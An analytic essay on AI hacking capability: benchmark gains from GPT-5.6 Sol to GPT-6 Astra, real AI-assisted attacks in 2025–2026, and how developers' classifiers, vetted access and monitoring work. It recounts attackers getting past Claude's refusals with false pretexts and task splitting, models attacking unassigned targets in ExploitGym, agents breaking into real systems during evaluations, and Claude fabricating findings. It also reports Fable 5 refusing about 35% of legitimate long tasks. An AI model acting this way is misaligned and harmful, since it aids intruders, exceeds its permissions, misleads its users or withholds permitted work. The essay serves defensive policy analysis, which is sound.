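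## GPT-6 Astra: what improved between two generations

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra was so much better at hacking that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, after pausing part of the model's training for two weeks. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But testers gave both models short hacking tasks, long hacking tasks and tasks outside security, and the pattern of gains is some evidence of the cause. Better persistence should help most on long tasks in any subject, while better hacking technique should also help on short hacking tasks but make little difference outside security.

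### Short tasks and long attacks

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three suites that depend on persistence and technique to different degrees.

- Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks, so they mostly test technique.
- CyScenarioBench, the set of long attacks on which Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5, depends more on persistence.
- FrontierCyber gives the agent a goal on current, real software or hardware, with no planted flaw. The agent may have to find an unknown vulnerability and then exploit it, which takes both technique and persistence.

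| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: attacks on networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol could already do most of the short tasks in two of the three areas, but it completed only about a quarter of the long attacks. Astra more than doubled that share. We would expect this if Sol had most of the necessary technique but lacked persistence.

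However, a small gain in technique could have the same effect. If a model gets each step right 94% of the time, it finishes a 21-step attack 27% of the time. At 97.5% per step, it finishes 59% of the time. Because Sol already scores 94% on a short test, it is hard to tell from that test whether such a gain came from better technique or better checking.

Evasion hardly improved. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once, and the two it never solved must have been in evasion, since it averaged 100% in the other two areas. If persistence had improved, we might expect some gain in evasion too. Perhaps these tasks leave little room for second tries, because an intruder can't undo being noticed. Or they may need a technique that Astra hadn't learned.

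On FrontierCyber, Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. If Irregular's difficulty ratings are right, something other than difficulty, such as giving up early, made Sol fail most of the easy challenges. Astra's large gain on those challenges would then suggest that it no longer had this weakness. But the ratings are predictions, and Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings may be a poor guide to what AI models find difficult.

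### Old and new flaws on ExploitBench

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's score as 78.5%.

OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of old vulnerabilities inflated its score. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 Chrome flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to run its own code. Astra still needed technique to exploit the 2024 flaw, but its memory let it avoid the one the task was about.

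OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

Much of Astra's drop from 100% to 39% could come from a difference in scoring rather than from reliance on recall. On the original benchmark, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. The new score appears to be an average over attempts, because 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. A model that succeeds on 39% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). Real attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so Astra's figure would probably be lower than 92%. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code.

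The comparison with Sol on the new flaws is more useful, because Astra can't have read about them in training. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Giving the same model more room to work added 6 points, or about 18% of Astra's 33.5-point lead. The rest of the lead came from how well Astra used its turns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol on this test, so its lead didn't come from working longer.

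Astra also did well on an internal OpenAI test where memory of published flaws could hardly help, because all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. It succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol. Cheating is also unlikely to explain Astra's lead. OpenAI set traps around difficult tasks from ExploitGym, the exploit-development benchmark, to see whether models would attack something other than the assigned target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

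### Fewer tokens for the same work

In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without its source code. The benchmark uses 19 privately written programs, so a model can't have seen them in training. Given four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens. Irregular estimated that, across its own tests, each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming the same price per token.

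In UK AISI's budget study, token use fell more in hacking than in other subjects, which was tentative evidence of better hacking skill. Astra also became more efficient outside hacking. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The saving seems larger in hacking, but the OSWorld figure measures time and the hacking figures measure tokens or money, so they aren't directly comparable.

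### Days of work without human guidance

OpenAI also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as helpers.

Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

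Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets may have differed, or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and helpers. If the extra time and helpers explain the different results, a persistent agent can successfully attack targets that seem safe in shorter tests. OpenAI reports no equivalent runs with Sol, so its successful attacks with Astra show what Astra can do but not how much it improved.

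### Zero Energy

UK AISI's Zero Energy range does allow a comparison with Sol on a task of similar length. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the range as a simulated company network with no planted route in. An agent has to find a weakness that the designers missed, although they had modelled likely threats and put the design through a security review. The Last Ones does have a planted route, which an agent can eventually come across if it keeps going.

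The table uses figures from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three models, in November.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve it | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

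GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, and a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. With only eleven runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 76%. Even that rate would require an agent to work for nearly two days and seldom make a mistake it can't recover from.

The earlier model already had a perfect record, so GPT-6.2 Astra could not score higher, but it took only about a third as long. The shorter time could reflect either skill or persistence, as could the token savings in UK AISI's budget study.

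Sol's failures are also hard to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to UK AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A slower model can easily run out of time on a task that takes its successor 42.6 hours.

Several features of the test limit what it shows about real attacks:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes refusals an unlikely reason for Sol's failure, but it also means that the results don't describe the public versions.
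- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended. They had no login details, but UK AISI treats them as having started with a foothold inside the network. The range therefore tested moving through a network more than breaking into one.
- The network had automated security controls but no people watching for intruders and responding.

The absence of defenders matters most for the question of persistence, because the agents could spend two days on trial and error with no one trying to stop them. Evasion is also the only area where Irregular found no real improvement from Sol to Astra.

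The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up exploits or download tools. Any technique they used had to come from their training or from work they did during the run.

UK AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If Sol can move through the network from the inside but can't break in from the outside, for example, it is probably failing at the first stage for lack of technique rather than lack of persistence.

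### Hypotheses and home-made tools

UK AISI described the Astra models' work on Zero Energy as "original and experimental security research", according to Thesis9. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

The behaviour combines persistence with skill. Dropping a hypothesis after a failed experiment and repairing a broken tool count as persistence, because they are forms of checking and recovery. Thinking of a promising hypothesis about a well-defended network takes knowledge of how such networks fail. Writing a new tool takes programming skill and some idea of what the tool should do.

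Astra behaves similarly when it has no domain knowledge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it played unfamiliar games without instructions. When it could run code, it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened in the game. None of this requires security training, so the habit of experimenting and building tools seems to be general.

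Astra showed the same habit in Irregular's tests, where it found a way for a phone app to change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. Astra took apart the relevant phone software, then confirmed that the exploit worked on its own app's databases before using it on the target message. General caution explains the trial run, but Astra also had to understand how the phone controlled access to the messages.

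The ARC-AGI-3 results also show how much an agent's persistence can depend on its scaffold. In the standard setup, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. When the scaffold also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. On the games that both setups solved, Astra used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved. A scaffold that keeps better track of the agent's work could therefore account for part of a rise in hacking scores, even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's coding scaffold, Codex, now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session.

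### Gains outside hacking

If Astra's hacking improved because of general persistence, Astra should also have improved on long tasks outside security. The table compares Sol and Astra on ten tests, and the hacking tests are in the second half. The last column compares odds, as in the table for Mythos Preview. All scores except those on CyScenarioBench come from OpenAI.

| Test | Subject | Sol | Astra | Odds multiplied by |
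|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
| Internal test | Database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Finding flaws | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym | Developing exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
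| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| ExploitBench, new flaws | Developing exploits | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |

The gains from Sol to Astra cover about the same range in both halves of the table, so the table gives no evidence that hacking improved for a reason specific to hacking. For Mythos Preview, by contrast, the odds of success rose about twelvefold on ExploitGym but only about threefold in programming.

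But the gains outside hacking are very uneven, which is odd if one general ability caused them. Software engineering scores hardly improved, though DeepSWE may be near its practical ceiling, since recent models from Anthropic and Google also score about 74%. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which could explain the gain on AutomationBench.

Biology offers a better contrast between knowledge and agentic ability. In SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI's system card reports, Astra did no better than Sol on two sets of questions, scoring 65.9% against Sol's 66.5% on one about human pathogens and 61.6% against 67.6% on the other. But when the task was to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol 69%. Astra therefore seems to have improved at long biology tasks without gaining more knowledge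 of biology. However, reproducing an AI model is largely programming, so better programming could also explain the gain.

Astra is better than Sol at retrieving details from very long texts, which is one part of persistence. On OpenAI's test of this ability, which has no connection to hacking, Astra scored 96.3% on the longest texts, up from 73.8% for Sol. An agent that can find an old result in its own record is less likely to repeat a failed attack or overlook a password it has already found.

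General indices can miss gains of this kind. Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Predicting Astra's hacking performance from that index would give far too low a figure, and the gap would look like special hacking skill. But the same method would leave a large gap in command-line science, where hacking skill is of little use.

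### What OpenAI says about cyber training

The breadth of the gains doesn't rule out security training. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. If OpenAI kept that training for later models, both Sol and Astra had it, so comparing them would not show the effect of adding it.

OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms. The system card says reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", which is close to a definition of persistence. The card's section on data and training doesn't mention practice on security tasks. *Path to Astra* describes training Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, but doesn't say whether OpenAI also trained it to find or exploit flaws.

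Anthropic said it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. OpenAI has not said whether it did so with Astra, and its silence should not be read as a denial, especially given what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could help most by disclosing whether Astra got more security practice than Sol. If the amount stayed the same, general training would be the likelier cause of Astra's better hacking. If it rose a lot, the similar gains in other subjects could be a coincidence, because OpenAI may have added practice in those subjects too.

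## Real attacks with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Real attackers use whatever works, so their choices are some evidence of which abilities matter outside laboratory tests, where testers set the conditions. In the known cases, which may not be typical, attackers have relied mostly on AI's speed and persistence, using ordinary tools to exploit familiar weaknesses.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

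In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

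The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Almost nothing |
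| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the details and approved access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented every phase | Almost nothing |

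Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, and did not publish a count of tasks. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of the time was about 4%, but a few minutes spent deciding whether to go ahead can matter more than hours of scanning.

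The attackers overwhelmingly used open-source tools that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of the software they wrote was for connecting Claude to those tools. Claude needed some hacking skill to write attack code for the flaws it found, but Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development. The company concluded that offensive capability increasingly comes from coordinating ordinary tools.

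The campaign depended more on persistence than on cyber skill, though some of that persistence came from the attackers' framework. Claude could resume an attack over several days without a person having to reconstruct its progress, but the framework recorded the state of each attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

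### The mismatch with the Sonnet 4.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it detected a campaign in which Claude had done most of the work. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported that red teamers, who attack systems with permission to test them, had found the model unable to run mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. Anthropic described the campaign six weeks after the release.

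Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the attackers used, but the dates suggest it was older than Sonnet 4.5. An older model would make the mismatch larger, because Sonnet 4.5 did better on Anthropic's CTFs than any earlier model. It would also make hacking training a less likely explanation for the campaign's success, because the defensive security training Anthropic has described was for Sonnet 4.5.

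The system card's evidence was more mixed than the red teamers' verdict. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on the expert-level challenges in a set of 23 CTFs. Anthropic also tested the model on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, where it had to reach and steal important data. All models failed on the same five networks, which Anthropic took as a sign of a critical gap in autonomy. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on others, including a type of 30-machine network on which every earlier model had failed, so it could already complete some whole attacks without help.

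#### Too little scaffold, or too few attempts

Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 an ordinary command line on these networks. It left out an available specialised attack scaffold because models had become more capable. The real attackers had a purpose-built framework, which would have helped most in long attacks, where an agent can easily lose track of its progress.

The model also had only five attempts at each network. If that was true of all five networks where it failed, all 25 of those attempts failed. A model with an 11% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all 25 about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The same 11% chance against 30 real targets would produce about three successful intrusions. Real attempts aren't independent, and company networks differ from simulated ones, so we can't infer Claude's true success rate from this. But a model can fail every time in a small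 test and still be useful in a large campaign.

#### Human direction

The red teamers were judging whether the model could work mostly alone. In the campaign, people chose the targets, approved each escalation and checked Claude's claims. Their checks came where Claude was weakest. An agent that invents a password and builds its next steps on it may waste the rest of a run, while a person checking its work can discard the password in a minute.

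Both of Anthropic's statements could therefore be true. Anthropic may also have known about the campaign when it published the system card, since its main investigation began in mid-September and took ten days. If so, it may not have counted an attack with several human approvals as "mostly autonomous".

#### Easier targets

An attacker with 30 targets can succeed by breaking into the few with the weakest defences. A tester who reports that five networks held out is describing the harder targets. Anthropic doesn't describe the defences of the organisations that Claude got into, so we can't tell how much weak defences contributed to its success.

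The scaffold and the human help are the better-supported explanations because Anthropic documented both. Anthropic could separate their effects by running the attackers' model on the five unsolved networks with a similar scaffold, once with people approving and checking the work and once without. None of the three explanations requires Claude to have had exploit skills that the tests missed.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

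AI-assisted attacks did not immediately become common after this campaign. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into real systems during a security evaluation. This was one of several such incidents that summer involving different companies' models. In most of them, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

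The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. In it, three officials described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined frameworks designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access to other models from illegal resellers.

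The officials stressed that none of the weaknesses was new. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the change was in "how quickly and persistently threat actors can conduct attacks" at low cost. The effects ranged from outages to system takeovers, but standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

The NCSC's "persistently" has a slightly different meaning from general agentic persistence. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists four advantages the agency thinks the frameworks have over attackers without them: speed, exhaustive searching, immediate learning from failures and low cost at scale. Learning from failures is part of agentic persistence. Exhaustive searching may be too, but a program that can't plan or recover can also search exhaustively by trying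 every option in turn. Speed and low cost are separate advantages that would help even an agent that gave up easily.

An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, gives a better idea of what the model itself contributed. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a type of flaw that security professionals have known about for decades. Loui credited both the scaffold and the model's training data. The model clearly supplied some domain knowledge, but such knowledge is common, and 90 minutes is short compared with the day or two that the best agents have since spent on hardened test networks.

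The attacks the NCSC described in November match only part of its earlier forecast for the period to 2027. The NCSC had predicted that AI's most significant effect would come through vulnerability research and exploit development, and that AI tools would also increase the number of attacks on known flaws that organisations hadn't patched. The attacks it described were mainly on known, unpatched flaws, which are less demanding to exploit.

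### The December warning

A week later, the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its evidence was the Astra models' success on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, not a new kind of real attack.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise the networks of some British companies, particularly those that don't meet recognised security standards. The agency added that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable.

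The two warnings are compatible because the November post describes what attackers were doing, often with cheap open models, while the December one describes what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off. Attackers may not have had access to those models, or may not have needed them. The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and real attacks will then better show whether attackers want the extra ability.

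### Why the known attacks may not be typical

Persistent attacks are easier to notice. The NCSC says current frameworks are noisy, meaning they generate a lot of activity that defenders can see. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 campaign because the attack was sustained. An attacker who used Claude for a single afternoon to develop one exploit, then carried out the intrusion by hand, would have been much harder to spot.

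Nobody knows the real numbers, but a made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose AI agents carry out 80 noisy attacks and 20 quiet ones, and defenders detect half of the noisy attacks but only one in twenty of the quiet ones. Defenders would then know of 40 noisy attacks and one quiet one. Quiet attacks would make up 20% of all attacks but only about 2% of the known ones.

Investigators also have to work out whether an attacker used AI, and they often infer this from speed. Anthropic took a rate of several operations per second as proof that a model was acting autonomously. If people use an AI-written exploit at human speed, investigators may record the attack as an ordinary one. When an attacker runs an open model on private hardware, no developer can see how it is used.

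Even attackers with access to rare skill may have little reason to use it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), a November news release, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. An attacker who can get in through one of these doesn't need to use a new exploit, which loses much of its value once defenders discover it.

Figures on ordinary breaches support the same conclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 31% of breaches in data from the telecoms company Verizon began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. The other 69% began in other ways, such as with stolen login details. The rise could mean that AI is making exploitation easier, but the figure doesn't separate new flaws from known ones, or attacks with AI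 from those without.

The known attacks are good evidence that a moderately skilled agent can do real damage if it persists and has suitable tools, but much weaker evidence that attackers lack more skilled agents.

### What would show scarce skill in real attacks

An exploit for a previously unknown flaw in well-defended software, such as a current browser, would be some evidence of AI's cyber skill if the AI had developed it. An attacker's use of AI doesn't establish that, because a person may have written or bought the exploit. In a blog post reported by The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing risk of exploitation at scale to AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". When such people use AI in an attack, much of the skill may be their own.

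The most convincing evidence would be a record of the agent's work. If it showed that the operator gave only a goal and the agent found the flaw and developed a reliable exploit, the technique must have come from the agent. Developers can keep such records for closed models. For open models, investigators depend on what attackers leave behind, although Loui's account of the attack in Argentina shows that investigators sometimes learn what instructions an agent received.

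A quiet intrusion could also be evidence of cyber skill. An agent that moved through a monitored network for weeks without setting off alarms would need to know what defenders look for, and persistence alone wouldn't give it that knowledge. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its tests, so several such intrusions would suggest that agents had gained a skill they recently lacked.

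Attackers' choice of model is a less direct clue. As long as old open models are good enough, the attacks can't depend on rare skill. If attackers began to pay much more for the strongest models, they might want either better exploits or fewer mistakes on long tasks. Investigators could test which by rebuilding a victim's network and running an old and a new model on it with the same framework and budget. If the old model repeatedly reached the same flaw but couldn't exploit it, even with a record of everything it had already tried, the new model's advantage would probably be skill.

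## Which safeguards act on which ability

In the known attacks, AI agents relied mostly on persistence and ordinary tools, so withholding exploit techniques from the models would probably have prevented few of these attacks. Developers can also restrict how an agent works, limit who may use it and for what, or make targets harder to attack.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Does it still work once anyone can download the model? |
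|---|---|---|
| Leaving hacking tasks out of training | Domain skill | Until somebody adds the practice |
| Filtering text about hacking out of the training data | Domain skill | Partly, since relearning takes effort and good data |
| Unlearning (further training to remove knowledge from a finished model) | Domain skill | Less well than filtering |
| Limits on long autonomous runs | Persistence | No |
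| Monitoring across sessions | Persistence | No |
| Training the model to refuse | Use | Weakly |
| Classifiers that block requests | Use | Only where a hosting company runs them |
| Vetted access | Use | No |
| Patching and hardening | The target | Yes |

Sorting safeguards by the ability they act on is approximate. Monitoring across sessions, for instance, can reveal an attack spread over many requests, but it doesn't make an agent less persistent.

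### What Anthropic's classifiers allow and block

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic says those on Opus 5 work in two stages. A small detector called a probe examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to recognise harmful hacking requests, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long agentic tasks because these can enable widespread abuse.

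For Fable 5, Anthropic divides security work into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need it.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading detection, copying out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one machine to another | Block |
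| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, IT administration, analysing logs | Allow |

Opus 5 follows the same policy, except that any user may have it search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities among the uses its classifiers still block. A compiled program is the version a computer runs, and it is much harder for people to read than source code.

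Anthropic roughly separates defenders from attackers by whether they are working with source code or compiled programs, since developers have the source code of their own software and attackers often have only the compiled version. The method is imperfect because anyone can read open-source code and, as Anthropic acknowledges, some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs for flaws. But the company argues that finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

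The classifiers block exploit generation whether the model learned it from security exercises or ordinary programming. Anthropic applied the same principle to Sonnet 5, choosing safeguards by comparing the model's hacking skill with that of other models, even though it attributed that skill to general ability.

### How often the classifiers intervene

Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go by default to Opus 4.8, which is much weaker at writing exploits.

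Anthropic also counted interventions on FrontierBench, a set of 74 command-line tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering.

| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model that the classifiers flagged | 5% | 42% |
| Runs with at least one flagged call | 4% | 26% |
| Score | 44.4% | 33.7% |

FrontierBench isn't a hacking test, so most of these flags were probably false alarms. Some weren't about security at all, because Fable 5 at launch also diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, and FrontierBench includes computational biology. The 42% therefore probably overstates the burden of the cyber classifiers alone.

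Fable 5's flagged runs were on average at least twice as long as its other runs. They made up 26% of its runs but contained at least 42% of its calls. Longer runs may give the classifiers more chances to flag something, or the switch to Opus 4.8 may make a run longer. The switch probably also lowered Fable 5's score, since Opus 4.8 alone scored only 18.7%.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They can affect people who do long technical work much more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic work, and labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

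Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic withdrew the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model returned with a stricter classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

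Mercor's tests fit that warning. After the return, Fable 5's score for debugging with data from running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on professional-services work barely changed. But these results don't establish that the classifier caused the drop.

Anthropic later allowed source-code searches on Fable 5.1 too, although it is a better hacker than Fable 5. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Opus 5 therefore probably has lighter restrictions both because it is weaker at exploitation and because of a policy change that didn't depend on that weakness.

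### Vetted access

Blocking penetration testing for everyone would also block the people who do it for a living. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Vetted access means checking both before work begins, rather than relying on a classifier to infer them from a conversation.

Anthropic first gave Mythos models only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Its separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when it gained three tiers and began to include Mythos models.

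A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes the tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to intrusions and analysing malware. Individual researchers can apply for it.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing, and only organisations can get it.
- Specialized Access is the highest tier. Each step up removes more blocks but requires stricter identity checks and security controls.

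Participants in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must normally let Anthropic retain data, with a temporary exception on Mythos 5.2 for some customers who already had a zero-retention arrangement. People outside the programme get much less help, because the general models' safeguards block "most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Anthropic also gives customers the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns findings and suggested patches. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. An attacker therefore has few opportunities to direct the model's persistence or skill, though defenders still benefit fully from both.

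OpenAI also vets users before giving them its strongest hacking tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. A small organisation with no security staff may never apply, even if it needs the help most.

### The layers on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts. When it tested attempts to get prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude any protection from the classifiers.

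Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and monitoring of those accounts takes in more context. OpenAI also made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations. With a similar aim, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, which helps it detect attacks that span many requests. In the 2025 espionage campaign, each small task looked harmless unless seen as part of the whole pattern.

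These measures suit persistent attacks, which leave a longer record than a single session of exploit development.

OpenAI also has to guard against an agent that breaks into a system when no user asked it to. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. Vetting users can't prevent this kind of harm, because the user may have done nothing wrong.

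### What withholding cyber training can achieve

If most of the gain in hacking ability comes from general training, a developer that leaves out cyber training prevents only the smaller part of that gain. Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and its launch announcement says the same of Opus 4.8, although the Opus 4.8 system card doesn't mention this. Even so, the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 for Opus 4.8 to 99 for Opus 5.

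Retries can also make up for part of the missing skill. Opus 5 wrote a full Firefox exploit in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. If trials were independent, Opus 5 would succeed at least once in five trials 97.6% of the time (1 − 0.476⁵), though the true figure is probably lower. Attackers often develop exploits on a private copy of the software, where failed attempts trigger no alerts.

The gap can also close as general models improve. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, completed 67.6% of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. Whether or not Opus 5.5 was trained on security tasks, Anthropic now relies on safeguards that limit how the model is used to keep that ability from the public.

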